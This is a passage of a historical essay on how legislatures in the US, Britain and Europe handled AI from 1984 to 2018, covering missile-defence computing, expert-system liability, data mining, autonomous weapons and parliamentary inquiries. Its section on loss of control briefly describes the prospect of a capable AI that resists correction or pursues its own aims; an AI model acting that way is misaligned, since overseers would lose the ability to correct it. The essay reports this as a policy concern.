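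Senators challenged officials on the issue at a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 25 April 1984. The witnesses included Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Cooper, DARPA's director, who both accepted that a computer might have to trigger the weapons. According to press accounts, Paul Tsongas, a Massachusetts Democrat, then suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president because it would at least always be on line. He asked whether anybody had told Reagan that he was out of the decision, and Keyworth replied that he certainly had not. Joe Biden, then a senator from Delaware, asked what would happen if the president made a mistake and provoked a real Soviet attack. Cooper answered that the technology might make it impossible for the president to make a mistake. Biden said this had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

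Cooper's answer was poor, but it made a serious point. A person with only seconds to decide may just press a button when prompted by a screen, and a well-designed machine might do better. Biden's objection was also serious, because nobody could know beforehand that the machine was well designed. Even without settling that point, the senators could see that the officials had not thought much about who would be responsible.

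Tsongas's joke was closer to government policy than it may have sounded. Cooper also ran Strategic Computing, the Pentagon's new AI programme. According to Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002), he made his computer scientists present it to generals and members of Congress as a set of products, including robot tanks and an R2-D2 for fighter pilots. In the plan it gave Congress in October 1983, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, DARPA anticipated "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack. The following year, according to a news report by Schwartz, Pentagon officials told Congress that people and computers would be "collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems".

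In the month of the hearing, a dispute also arose over an OTA background paper on space-based missile defence. Its author was Ashton Carter, a consultant who was very critical of the idea and much later became secretary of defense. The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing numerous errors, but OTA did not. Senator Orrin Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the office. *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, an attack on OTA by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, presents the episode as proof of bias.

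### The computer scientists' objections

The most persistent critics were computer professionals, whose own field stood to gain from the money. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as a mailing list about nuclear war among researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, and incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan's missile defence speech. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes an early argument inside the group about whether to say that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Members mostly chose to say it would not work, because they could speak as experts on that point.

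In 1984 three of CPSR's leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against using AI for decisions where a mistake could be devastating. They wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". Designers can prepare a program only for circumstances they have thought of, and war produces many others. The argument applied to any complicated program and did not depend on how intelligent AI was.

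Programmers normally make software reliable by letting people use it, finding the faults and correcting them. This would not work for missile defence, because nobody could test the system under realistic conditions short of a nuclear war, and the enemy would be trying to surprise it. In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from an advisory panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) for these reasons. He had no general objection to military work. Parnas wrote that at the first meetings "I could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone", and he thought some of his colleagues were delighted by the endless supply of hard problems. In an essay on AI published with his resignation, he argued that rules copied from human experts would not solve the problem, because programs that use them do well on some cases and badly on others without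 warning.

The argument reached the national newspapers, which covered a debate at MIT in 1985 between four prominent computer scientists, as Jacky (2023) recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of his writings from the time. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted notes for a reply that July, filed under his initials as JMC (1985). He thought that simulation and mathematical proofs about programs could do much to check the software, and that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack. The Pentagon's missile defence office appointed a panel from industry, government and universities, the Eastport Study Group. *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that suitable software was feasible within several years, but only if the designers avoided a single central program and let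 parts of the system fight semi-independently.

OTA weighed both sides in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) and judged that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. I think most readers of the two cases would agree that the critics had the stronger argument, because McCarthy's point about deterrence only helps if a shield that might not work would impress the Soviet Union.

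The evidence on autonomous weapons was thinner. CPSR accused Strategic Computing of leading to "killer robots", and asked who would write a robot tank's rules for firing and how the tank would recognise children in its path. DARPA's plan called for a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. By Roland's account, this needed an expert system that applied 7,000 rules a second, when existing ones managed 50 to 100. In 1985 the test vehicle drove itself about half a mile along a Colorado road at three miles an hour. Shadows and mud on the road confused it. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. CPSR was right about what the planners wanted, but the machines were far from able to make the decisions it feared.

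### The human-decision clause

Congress answered Tsongas's question in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (U.S. Congress, 1987), which became law on 4 December 1987. Section 224 applies to command and control systems for defence against ballistic missiles in the boost phase and the post-boost phase, when a missile releases its warheads. No federal agency may plan, fund or support the development of such a system if it could start directing damaging or lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of ...".

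The word "affirmative" matters most because it means somebody must choose to fire, so a system that fires unless an officer stops it would break the law. The limit also covers planning, so an agency cannot build an automatic system and promise to keep it switched off.

The rest of the clause is looser. It does not mention the president, and "appropriate level" could mean a colonel at a console. It requires a human decision to begin firing but arguably not for each shot, so an officer might release the weapons and leave the computer to pick the targets. It also does not cover warheads in mid-flight, offensive weapons or anything in Strategic Computing. Given the five-minute limit, a stricter requirement might have ruled out boost-phase defence altogether, and many members did not want to go that far.

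Some of those who voted for the clause may have cared more about SDI than about computers. Congress grouped the clause with other restrictions, including limits on testing anti-missile systems and a ban on deploying one without a further law. Democrats had just regained control of the Senate, and many of them wanted to slow the programme for its own sake. As a non-profit, CPSR could not lobby for particular legislation, so any influence it had on the wording came through public debate.

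The clause remained in law after the programme ended. A government compilation of February 2025 still includes it as a note to the part of the US Code on missile defence, although Congress repealed the neighbouring section 222 in 2011. For most of that time it constrained nobody, because the United States never deployed a boost-phase defence. It became relevant again in January 2025, when President Trump ordered plans for space-based boost-phase interceptors. Members of Congress used the same idea in 2023 in bills on nuclear launch.

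### When an expert system is wrong

Expert systems raised the question of who would be responsible for their mistakes. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections by applying several hundred rules taken from specialists. In a 1979 evaluation, outside experts accepted its treatment in 65% of cases, a higher rate than any of the Stanford specialists achieved. Doctors never used it routinely, partly because nobody knew whether responsibility for a mistake would fall on the specialist who supplied the rules, the programmer, the seller, the hospital or the doctor who followed the advice.

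The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought mistakes of this sort were inherent in the method. In their view, beginners follow rules, while experts recognise situations from experience and often cannot state a rule. A rule-based program would therefore stay at the level of a competent beginner. By the late 1980s, Garvey recounts, the brothers could point with some relish to disappointing products on the market.

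West Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, examined the subject in the most detail. Its commission of inquiry on technology assessment, in which members and outside experts sat as equals, published a report in 1990 on the opportunities and risks of expert systems in production and medicine. Factories already had experience using such systems to configure products and diagnose faults, and in medicine a wrong answer could kill a patient. The commission's work also led the Bundestag to create a permanent technology assessment office that year.

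A 1985 European directive made producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it defined a product as a movable thing, and lawyers disagreed about whether that included software. Gijs de Vries, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, put the question to the European Commission in 1988. Lord Cockfield answered for the Commission that the directive applied to software, just as it applied to handicrafts and works of art. This short written exchange dealt with the practical issue more directly than most speeches on AI.

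Neither body had many accidents to use as evidence. The worst medical software failure of the decade involved the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Its control program contained no AI, but the case supported worries about software in general and showed how long a manufacturer could deny that a program was at fault.

### Loss of control

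Tsongas and Biden were asking about control in a narrower sense than the one common today. They feared that officials would hand a decision to a machine too unreliable to make it. Officials could avoid that by keeping the decision themselves, as section 224 requires. Such a rule would not remove the separate danger of a capable system that resists correction or pursues its own aims.

As early as 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that people would need it to be docile enough to stay under control. Garvey's history mentions no legislator who raised this concern. In 1980s politics, the "threat" of AI was that Japan might build it first. The best-known critics of AI did not raise the concern either. They argued that AI did not work, which gave them little reason to worry about superintelligence. Joseph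 Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, pointed out in 1983 that the Japanese were promising roughly what Simon and Newell had promised in 1958.

CPSR might have broadened its warning about unanticipated situations, but its members' interests were changing. Membership peaked at about 3,100 in 1988–89 and fell to 1,800 by 1995. With the Cold War over, the organisation turned to privacy and civil liberties online, and its newsletter published less and less about machines that make decisions.

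## 1988 to 2011: AI leaves the debate while its issues continue under other names

Legislators lost interest in AI at about the same time as did the computer scientists who had campaigned against its military uses. Between 1988 and 1993 the United States, Britain and Japan ended the programmes that politicians had argued over a few years earlier, mostly without debating the decision.

### How the programmes ended

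The Pentagon was able to wind down Strategic Computing without a separate vote in Congress because the programme's money was in the defence budget. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician, took over the DARPA office that ran most of it. He thought AI had been oversold, so he cut its funding sharply and moved money to parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors. By 1993 DARPA had spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing and no longer ran a programme by that name.

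In Britain, a committee under the industrialist Austin Bide recommended a successor to Alvey in 1986. It would have cost about £1 billion and put much of its effort into getting firms to use the technology, as Lord Flowers had wanted in 1984. Ministers thought companies should pay for work close to the market, and in 1988 they settled for a much smaller programme. The Commons trade and industry committee looked at the subject in 1988–89, but only as part of an inquiry into the whole information technology industry. An official evaluation in 1991 found that Alvey had produced good research and taught rival firms to work together, but had not made the industry more competitive. By then Fujitsu, a participant in the Fifth Generation project, had bought 80% of ICL, an Alvey contractor.

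The ten-year Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, having spent roughly $400 million. Its researchers had built parallel machines that ran logic programs, but ordinary workstations had become so much faster that few customers wanted special hardware. The trade ministry offered the software free to anyone.

American computer scientists called the project a failure, and many claimed that they had never taken it seriously. Garvey points out that nobody judged the Western programmes by the same standard. He quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who considered the programme already a success because "We've got the money."

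Legislators had little reason to be stricter. They had backed these programmes because Japan was spending, and few had asked what an AI programme should achieve. When Japan's economy collapsed in the early 1990s, they lost their argument for spending.

### The end of the Office of Technology Assessment

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and had promised to cut the legislature's own costs. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said that it duplicated the work of other bodies and was too slow, since a debate could end before the study it had prompted was finished. Some conservatives still resented its work on missile defence. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save it, and the House voted at one point to keep a smaller version, but the Senate did not agree. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, after 23 years and about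 750 publications.

The closure had nothing to do with AI and may not have changed how much attention Congress gave it. OTA's main treatment of the subject was a 1985 case study on research funding, and a surviving OTA might not have returned to it during the AI winter. The broader loss was Congress's own technical staff. The Congressional Research Service still wrote briefings, but it rarely had the time or the outside panels for a two-year study. In 2002 Congress asked its auditors, now the Government Accountability Office, to try technology assessment, and they began with the use of fingerprints and face recognition at the border. For most large technical questions, Congress had to ask an agency to hire the National Academies, a private institution whose expert committees advise the government. Members had far less influence over that process than over OTA, as became clear when they ordered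 a study that was supposed to cover AI.

### Supercomputers, drones and data mining

American politicians' concern about foreign supercomputers outlasted their concern about Japanese AI. Al Gore, who had chaired the 1982 robotics hearings and was now a senator, sponsored the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, which coordinated federal research on fast computers, software and a national research network. Congress justified the act partly by finding that foreign competitors were challenging America's lead, much as Fuqua had argued eight years before. Funding from the act helped pay for Mosaic, the 1993 web browser that made the internet easy to use. Programmers wrote Mosaic at a centre in Illinois, one of those the National Science Foundation had set up when Congress increased the foundation's supercomputer budget in 1984, partly out of fear of Japanese AI.

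Congress returned to driverless military vehicles in the defence authorisation law of October 2000. Section 220 set a goal that a third of the deep-strike aircraft fleet be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, argued that the public would no longer accept heavy casualties. The law referred to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", which implies a human operator. This wording let members set ambitious targets without reopening the question of who decides to fire, which Congress had answered for missile defence in 1987.

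Remote control works poorly for a ground vehicle that loses its radio link or has to avoid a ditch, so meeting the targets depended on AI after all. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best one drove 7.4 miles. The following year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford team that had relied heavily on machine learning won $2 million. DARPA's test vehicle had covered only half a mile in 1985. Despite this progress, the armed forces missed both targets.

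Total Information Awareness caused the biggest political fight of the period over what would now count as AI. DARPA began the programme in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to develop software that would search travel, financial, medical and other records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. Related projects worked on recognising people at a distance and translating foreign speech. John Poindexter, President Reagan's former national security adviser, directed the programme. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress over the Iran-Contra affair, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. Newspapers discovered the programme in November 2002.

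In January 2003 the Senate adopted an amendment by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that stopped most of the programme's funding unless the administration explained the programme to Congress within 90 days. The amendment also barred using the system on Americans without a further law. DARPA sent its report in May and changed the name to *Terrorism* Information Awareness. In July senators learned that Poindexter's office was also planning a market in which traders could bet on events such as assassinations. He resigned in August, and the defence spending law signed at the end of September cut off the programme's funds.

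Members argued almost entirely about privacy. Computer scientists also doubted that the programme would work, and the Association for Computing Machinery's policy committee said so in a letter to senators that January. Terrorists are so rare that even an accurate program would mostly flag innocent people. A program that wrongly flagged only one person in 1,000 would have flagged about 290,000 innocent people in a country of 290 million. The same problem affects any system that searches a large population for a few offenders, but Congress made no general rule about it. The law let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence under a classified annex, and journalists later reported that parts of the research had moved to an office at the National Security Agency. In 2007 Congress required agencies to report on their data mining.

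### Superhuman AI in a nanotechnology law

While the Senate was arguing with Poindexter, the House was working on a bill about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had warned in a widely read essay of April 2000 that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics could produce things that copied themselves beyond human control. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

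On 9 April 2003, the House science committee heard four witnesses on the social effects of nanotechnology. According to a summary of the session, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil expected a "golden age" of nanotechnology in the 2020s. He argued that giving up the research would only drive it underground. He said society had already built defences against one kind of self-copying machine, the computer virus, without regulation, and he expected it to do the same for any nanotechnology that copied itself.

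Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked each witness how long AI would take to surpass human intelligence. Their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, or 2028 to 2048. Langdon Winner, a political scientist, added that he hoped it would never happen. Kurzweil said the aim was to improve human performance, not to create a successor species.

Vicki Colvin, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, thought the stories about self-copying machines untenable, but she wanted 5% of the budget to go to social, ethical and environmental research. Sherman praised the idea. When the committee met on 1 May to amend the bill, he and Chris Bell of Texas proposed making the 5% a legal minimum. Members rejected the proposal on a voice vote but accepted another of Sherman's amendments, also on a voice vote. The House Science Committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003),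 its report on the bill, describes this second amendment as making clear that ethical research included the possible development of "non-human intelligence".

Sherman explained his reasoning on the House floor on 7 May, in five minutes he got partly because other speakers were late (*Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, Congressional Record, 2003). He said that genetic engineering or computer engineering might create new levels of intelligence, which could protect people, compete with them or keep them as pets. He compared the situation to 1939, when Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about nuclear fission, less than a decade before governments had to deal with nuclear weapons. Sherman did not expect the problem to arrive within ten years, but thought it would take longer than that to work out what to do.

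Ralph Hall of Texas, the committee's senior Democrat, had just told the House that some of the worries about nanotechnology seemed "more in the realm of science fiction". He was more concerned about the health effects of tiny particles. His view was the more common one, although AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported that the debate lasted almost three hours and centred on possible effects on society. The House passed the bill 405 to 19.

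The wording on AI became more specific after two months of negotiation with the Senate, where Wyden was a lead sponsor. President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on 3 December 2003. Section 2(b)(10) requires the national programme to ensure that societal concerns "are considered" as the technology develops. These concerns include the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The Act is probably the first federal law to mention superhuman AI.

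The section also requires agencies to fund research on these concerns and publicise the results, the research centres to work on them, and the programme to hold public discussions, such as citizens' panels. Section 5(c)(6) ordered a one-time study of responsible development that was to cover the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The act does not restrict any research or name an official who must decide whether a project is too dangerous. It also applies only to AI that comes out of nanotechnology, so a powerful program running on ordinary chips would arguably fall outside it.

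### What the clause led to

The study went to the National Research Council, the National Academies' research arm, which held a workshop in March 2005 and published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee focused its analysis of responsible development on environmental, health and safety research. It had good reason to, since two teams had put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of rats and mice and found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary soot particles, and there was only about one paper on manufactured fine particles for every hundred on ordinary ones. The council reported that the government planned to spend $38.5 million on environmental, health and safety research in 2006, about 4% of the nanotechnology budget. In Britain, a 2004 report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had also asked for more work on toxicity.

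Some money went to wider questions. In 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two university centres on nanotechnology and society, in Arizona and California, and the Arizona centre studied human enhancement among other subjects. The centres did much less work on AI than on public attitudes and regulation. This was understandable, because toxicologists in 2005 could test nanotubes on rats, while nobody had a superhuman AI, or anything close to one, to examine.

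The clause is still law, although most of the interest in it has faded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, many of the act's provisions have no end date, although it authorised spending only through the 2008 budget. The AI wording remained after Congress last amended the act in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release. In PCAST (2023), the president's science advisers recommended ending or substantially revising the act because nanotechnology had matured. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) focused on laboratories, equipment and skilled staff.

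Sherman kept returning to the subject. In June 2008, as chairman of a foreign affairs subcommittee, he held a hearing on whether technologies for modifying human beings would start a new arms race. His concern was close to today's worry about loss of control, and he had raised it almost twenty years before Congress took it up widely. He had few allies, but the clause had passed easily because it cost nothing and was part of a popular bill that promised jobs to many members' districts.

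### Chess and quiz shows

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, who had beaten it in 1996. The win fulfilled a prediction Simon and Newell had made in 1958, about thirty years late, and Garvey treats it as the start of AI's recovery from its second winter. The press covered the match heavily, but it led to no well-known hearing or bill, and the AI Index's finding of few mentions in Congress before 2016 suggests that any reaction on the floor was small. Deep Blue could only play chess and did not threaten people's jobs, and American unemployment was below 5% and falling.

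More important technology was developing in places legislators had no reason to examine. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, left the United States for Toronto partly because he objected to computer scientists' work on Reagan's missile defence. From the mid-1980s the US Postal Service supplied images of handwritten digits to researchers at Bell Labs, who trained neural networks to read them, and by 1996 the technology was in commercial cheque-reading machines. Customers bought it as cheque-processing equipment and speech recognition as dictation software.

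IBM's Watson system, which had just beaten the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, played several members of Congress in Washington on 28 February 2011. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist who had once won on the show, beat it. Holt had also spent years trying unsuccessfully to persuade his colleagues to revive OTA.

### Silence or relabelling

Between 1988 and 2011, legislators continued to deal with the race for better computers, unmanned weapons and the analysis of personal records, but under names other than AI. Europe did the same with automated decisions. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a computer alone, such as decisions about credit or performance at work. An advantage of writing such rules without the term "AI" is that they cover a simple scoring formula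 as well as a neural network.

Legislators paid little attention to automation's effect on jobs, even under other names. Unemployment was low in the late 1990s, and when American manufacturing employment fell sharply after 2000, politicians mostly blamed trade with China and companies that moved work abroad. Control over very capable machines hardly came up apart from Sherman's efforts.

Relabelling also gave members who dealt with one application little reason to learn from another. In 2003 Congress shut down an AI programme over privacy concerns and, in a law on nanotechnology, ordered agencies to consider superhuman AI. Wyden was a leader on both, but the two debates were almost entirely separate.

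## 2012 to 2022: from committee inquiries to the first AI statutes

When legislators returned to AI, they first considered its use in weapons and cars, and only later held inquiries into the field itself. In 2012 a neural network built at the University of Toronto easily won a well-known image-recognition contest, and technology companies began hiring people who could build such programs, but hardly any politicians noticed. The main committee inquiries began in 2016, and Congress passed its first statutes devoted to AI at the end of 2020.

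### Weapons and cars

In April 2013 a group of charities launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Soon afterwards a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, asked governments to pause work on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. That June the Labour MP Nia Griffith raised the subject in a short Commons debate. The minister, Alistair Burt, answered that Britain had no plans to build such weapons but would not back a moratorium, because existing international law was enough. The European Parliament called for a ban in a 2014 resolution on drones and again in 2018.

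The Pentagon had already written its own rule, a directive of November 2012 that requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase is about as vague as the "appropriate level of authority" in the missile defence clause of 1987. Congress left the matter to the Pentagon.

The European Union passed a stricter rule in 2021, in the regulation that set up its defence research fund. The fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that leave people without meaningful control over choosing and engaging human targets. The rule covers the choice of targets, which the American clause of 1987 arguably did not. But it governs only one fund, and member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

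In September 2017 the US House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on driverless cars, by voice vote. It would have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet safety standards written for human drivers. It would also have stopped states from setting their own design rules, a restriction known as preemption. The Senate never passed its version. Several Democrats thought it too weak on safety, and in March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

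Britain had more success with the narrower question of who pays when a car causes an accident while driving itself. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Cars already had to be insured, so Parliament could extend the existing scheme without deciding how intelligent the cars were.

### Musk, Hawking and a game of Go

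In late 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk compared building it to "summoning the demon". Neither warning led directly to an inquiry. Legislators mostly cited them in questions to witnesses, which gave the witnesses a chance to offer reassurance. When Musk asked American governors in July 2017 to regulate AI before it was too late, Doug Ducey of Arizona said he was surprised by the request because he had spent his time in office getting rid of regulations.

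In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Experts had expected such a win to take another decade. Within days, South Korea's government promised about a trillion won for AI, and in July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The match made much less impression in Washington. Eight months later, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened a hearing on AI with a list of breakthroughs. The list included Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory and Watson's 2011 quiz victory, but not AlphaGo, according to the speech reprinted in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. AlphaGo influenced Congress mainly indirectly, through China's plan.

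### Cruz's hearing

A White House report was the immediate prompt for the hearing, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) cites the report as background and mentions its 23 recommendations. The report concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, should have little influence on current policy.

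Cruz chaired the hearing on 30 November 2016. He was mainly concerned that the United States might cede its lead to China, Russia or another government. He called it the first congressional hearing on AI, while Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, reported only that it was "billed as" the first. The House had discussed AI at length in 1983, but alongside supercomputers and Japan, so Cruz's claim is true if he meant a hearing solely on AI.

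Cruz did ask about long-term risk. According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), he brought up Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Musk's worry about the demon was justified. The witnesses saw no imminent threat. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called existing systems "idiot savants" that could handle only narrow kinds of data. But all the witnesses thought it was time to start considering the problem, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that imagining the worst outcomes was a good way to prevent them.

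Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, said general AI was "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). He preferred to work on questions that people could answer now. The panel considered liability more pressing, since nobody knew whether to blame the programmer, the user or the software for a mistake. Horvitz also worried about cultural bias in high-stakes systems.

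Most of the advice was to spend more on basic research, as researchers had also advised in 1983. It let the senators treat long-term risk as serious without having to take specific action. Brockman made the most concrete proposals. He called for public contests, better measurement of what AI could do, and coordinated work on safety.

### The European Parliament and the electronic person

In Europe, robots prompted legislators' interest in AI. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, led the European Parliament's work on robots for its legal affairs committee, which was worried about driverless cars, care robots and the chance that Europe would have to follow other countries' standards. Robot sales had risen 29% in 2014. The centre-right EPP Group's *AI* (2017) wrongly called the European Parliament the first parliament to debate robotics and AI, since the House of Lords had discussed both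 in January 1984.

Delvaux's draft of May 2016 contained the strongest warning about superhuman AI in any parliamentary text of the period. It warned that AI might surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades" and that people might lose control of what they had made if they were not ready. Future Timeline (2017), a futurist website, quoted the passage the following January, but by then the committee had weakened it. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) mentions only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellect "in the long-term" and does not mention losing control.

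The European Parliament adopted that sentence unchanged in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017. Members also called it essential that people control intelligent machines at all times, and asked for research into long-term risks. However, they asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose laws only on questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years. Such laws would probably not cover anything expected only in the long term. Their definition of a smart robot also required at least a minor physical body, which excluded programs running in a data centre.

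EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary on the European Parliament's site, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. In both counts, the votes in favour exceeded the absolute majority the procedure required. The Commission did not have to follow the request but had to explain any refusal.

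Members ranked civil liability first. The 1985 product liability directive required the victim to prove that a product was defective, which is hard when a robot has learned its behaviour after leaving the factory. The resolution listed several possible remedies, including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund. The last was to give the most advanced robots, in the long run, a legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.

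The idea of giving robots legal personality resembled company law, in which a firm can own money and owe damages without being human. It drew far more attention than the rest of Parliament's resolution. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose it, arguing that it overrated what robots could do and would let manufacturers escape responsibility. They had a good case, because a compulsory insurance scheme pays the victim without any new legal person, and another option in the resolution would already have limited the liability of manufacturers who paid into a fund. The Commission left the idea out of its plans, and in October 2020 Parliament declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

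Members also removed the committee's suggestion to examine a tax on work done by robots to pay for retraining people who lost their jobs. In the adopted resolution, they asked the Commission only to monitor job trends and consider how robots might affect social security systems.

### The House of Lords looks back

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which accounts for much of the 2018 spike in British speeches, began work on 29 June 2017 under the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. It was responding to progress in neural networks and a series of official reports, including one by the Commons science committee in October 2016. *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee's report, lists 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses over 22 sessions. Members also had a lesson in programming a neural network.

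The committee worried most that systems trained on old records would repeat old prejudices and that a few large firms would control most of the useful data. Its members wanted AI systems to be intelligible, and thought regulators might have to ban opaque ones in sensitive areas of life. They expected AI to eliminate many jobs and create many others, and asked for a large public investment in retraining. But they opposed a general AI law for the time being and preferred to leave regulation to existing bodies, guided by five ethical principles. One principle was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

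The committee discussed superintelligence but thought the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Its members had spent a day at DeepMind, a company founded to build general AI. They found "little to no progress" towards general AI, citing the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, and limited their report to narrow AI, which does specific tasks.

The Lords were unusual in looking at what earlier politicians had done. They commissioned Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, to research past British policy on AI, and published the results as an appendix to their report. In the opening chapter, they doubted the common story that Lighthill's 1973 report had caused the cuts in funding, and pointed to evidence that later accounts had exaggerated the early researchers' promises. They also quoted the former director of the Alvey programme,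 who thought it had spent too much on research and too little on turning the results into products.

The committee wrote that this history had informed its recommendations, and several of them are consistent with that. It proposed a growth fund for small AI firms and standard terms for university spin-outs, much as Lord Flowers had wanted more help for customers in 1984. The history's many failed predictions probably also made members more sceptical of general AI. That was a fair inference, but the record was a poor guide to methods that had only started working well around 2012.

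The committee criticised the UK's military definition of an autonomous system, which required the machine to understand higher-level intent. Hardly any weapon could meet that requirement, so the government could promise never to build autonomous weapons while building some that other countries would call autonomous. The Ministry of Defence declined to change the definition. The committee also proposed a global summit on AI. Britain hosted one in 2023, although it was mostly about dangers that the committee had set aside.

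### Washington in 2018

Will Hurd, a Texas Republican with a computer science degree, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led the House subcommittee on information technology, which held three hearings on AI between February and April 2018. Hurd wanted to know how the United States could keep its lead. Kelly was more concerned about bias. She cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software some judges used to predict reoffending had wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

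Company witnesses at the first hearing asked for little regulation. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel recommended "a light touch", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018). Oren Etzioni, who ran a non-profit AI institute, agreed and argued against requiring transparency by law. In his example, most parents would want their child diagnosed by a medical program that is right 99% of the time but cannot explain its diagnoses, rather than by one that can explain them but is right 80% of the time. The example is persuasive for medicine, where doctors can eventually check who was ill. It works less well for the courts Kelly had in mind, because a judge who keeps someone in jail never finds out whether that person would have reoffended.

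Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had worked in MIT's AI laboratory, asked how long it would take a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell from conversation whether the other party is human. Khosrowshahi guessed at least 20 years. Ian Buck of the chipmaker NVIDIA compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni said that machines might fool people fairly soon, because the test measures human gullibility, but that human-level intelligence was 20 to 25 years away or more.

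In *Rise of the Machines* (September 2018), Hurd and Kelly discussed four challenges: jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. The evidence on jobs was as inconsistent as it had been in the 1980s. They cited an Oxford study that put 47% of American jobs at risk and an OECD study that put 14% of jobs in its member countries at high risk. They proposed more research funding and better training, and wanted agencies to apply existing rules before writing new ones. The report covered only narrow AI, so it made no recommendations about superintelligence.

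Their argument about China relied on figures for research of every kind, not just AI. China's research spending had risen 200% between 2000 and 2015, and American officials expected it to pass that of the United States by the end of 2018, but it did not. One recommendation quickly became law when an act of January 2019 made government data open by default, as several witnesses had wanted.

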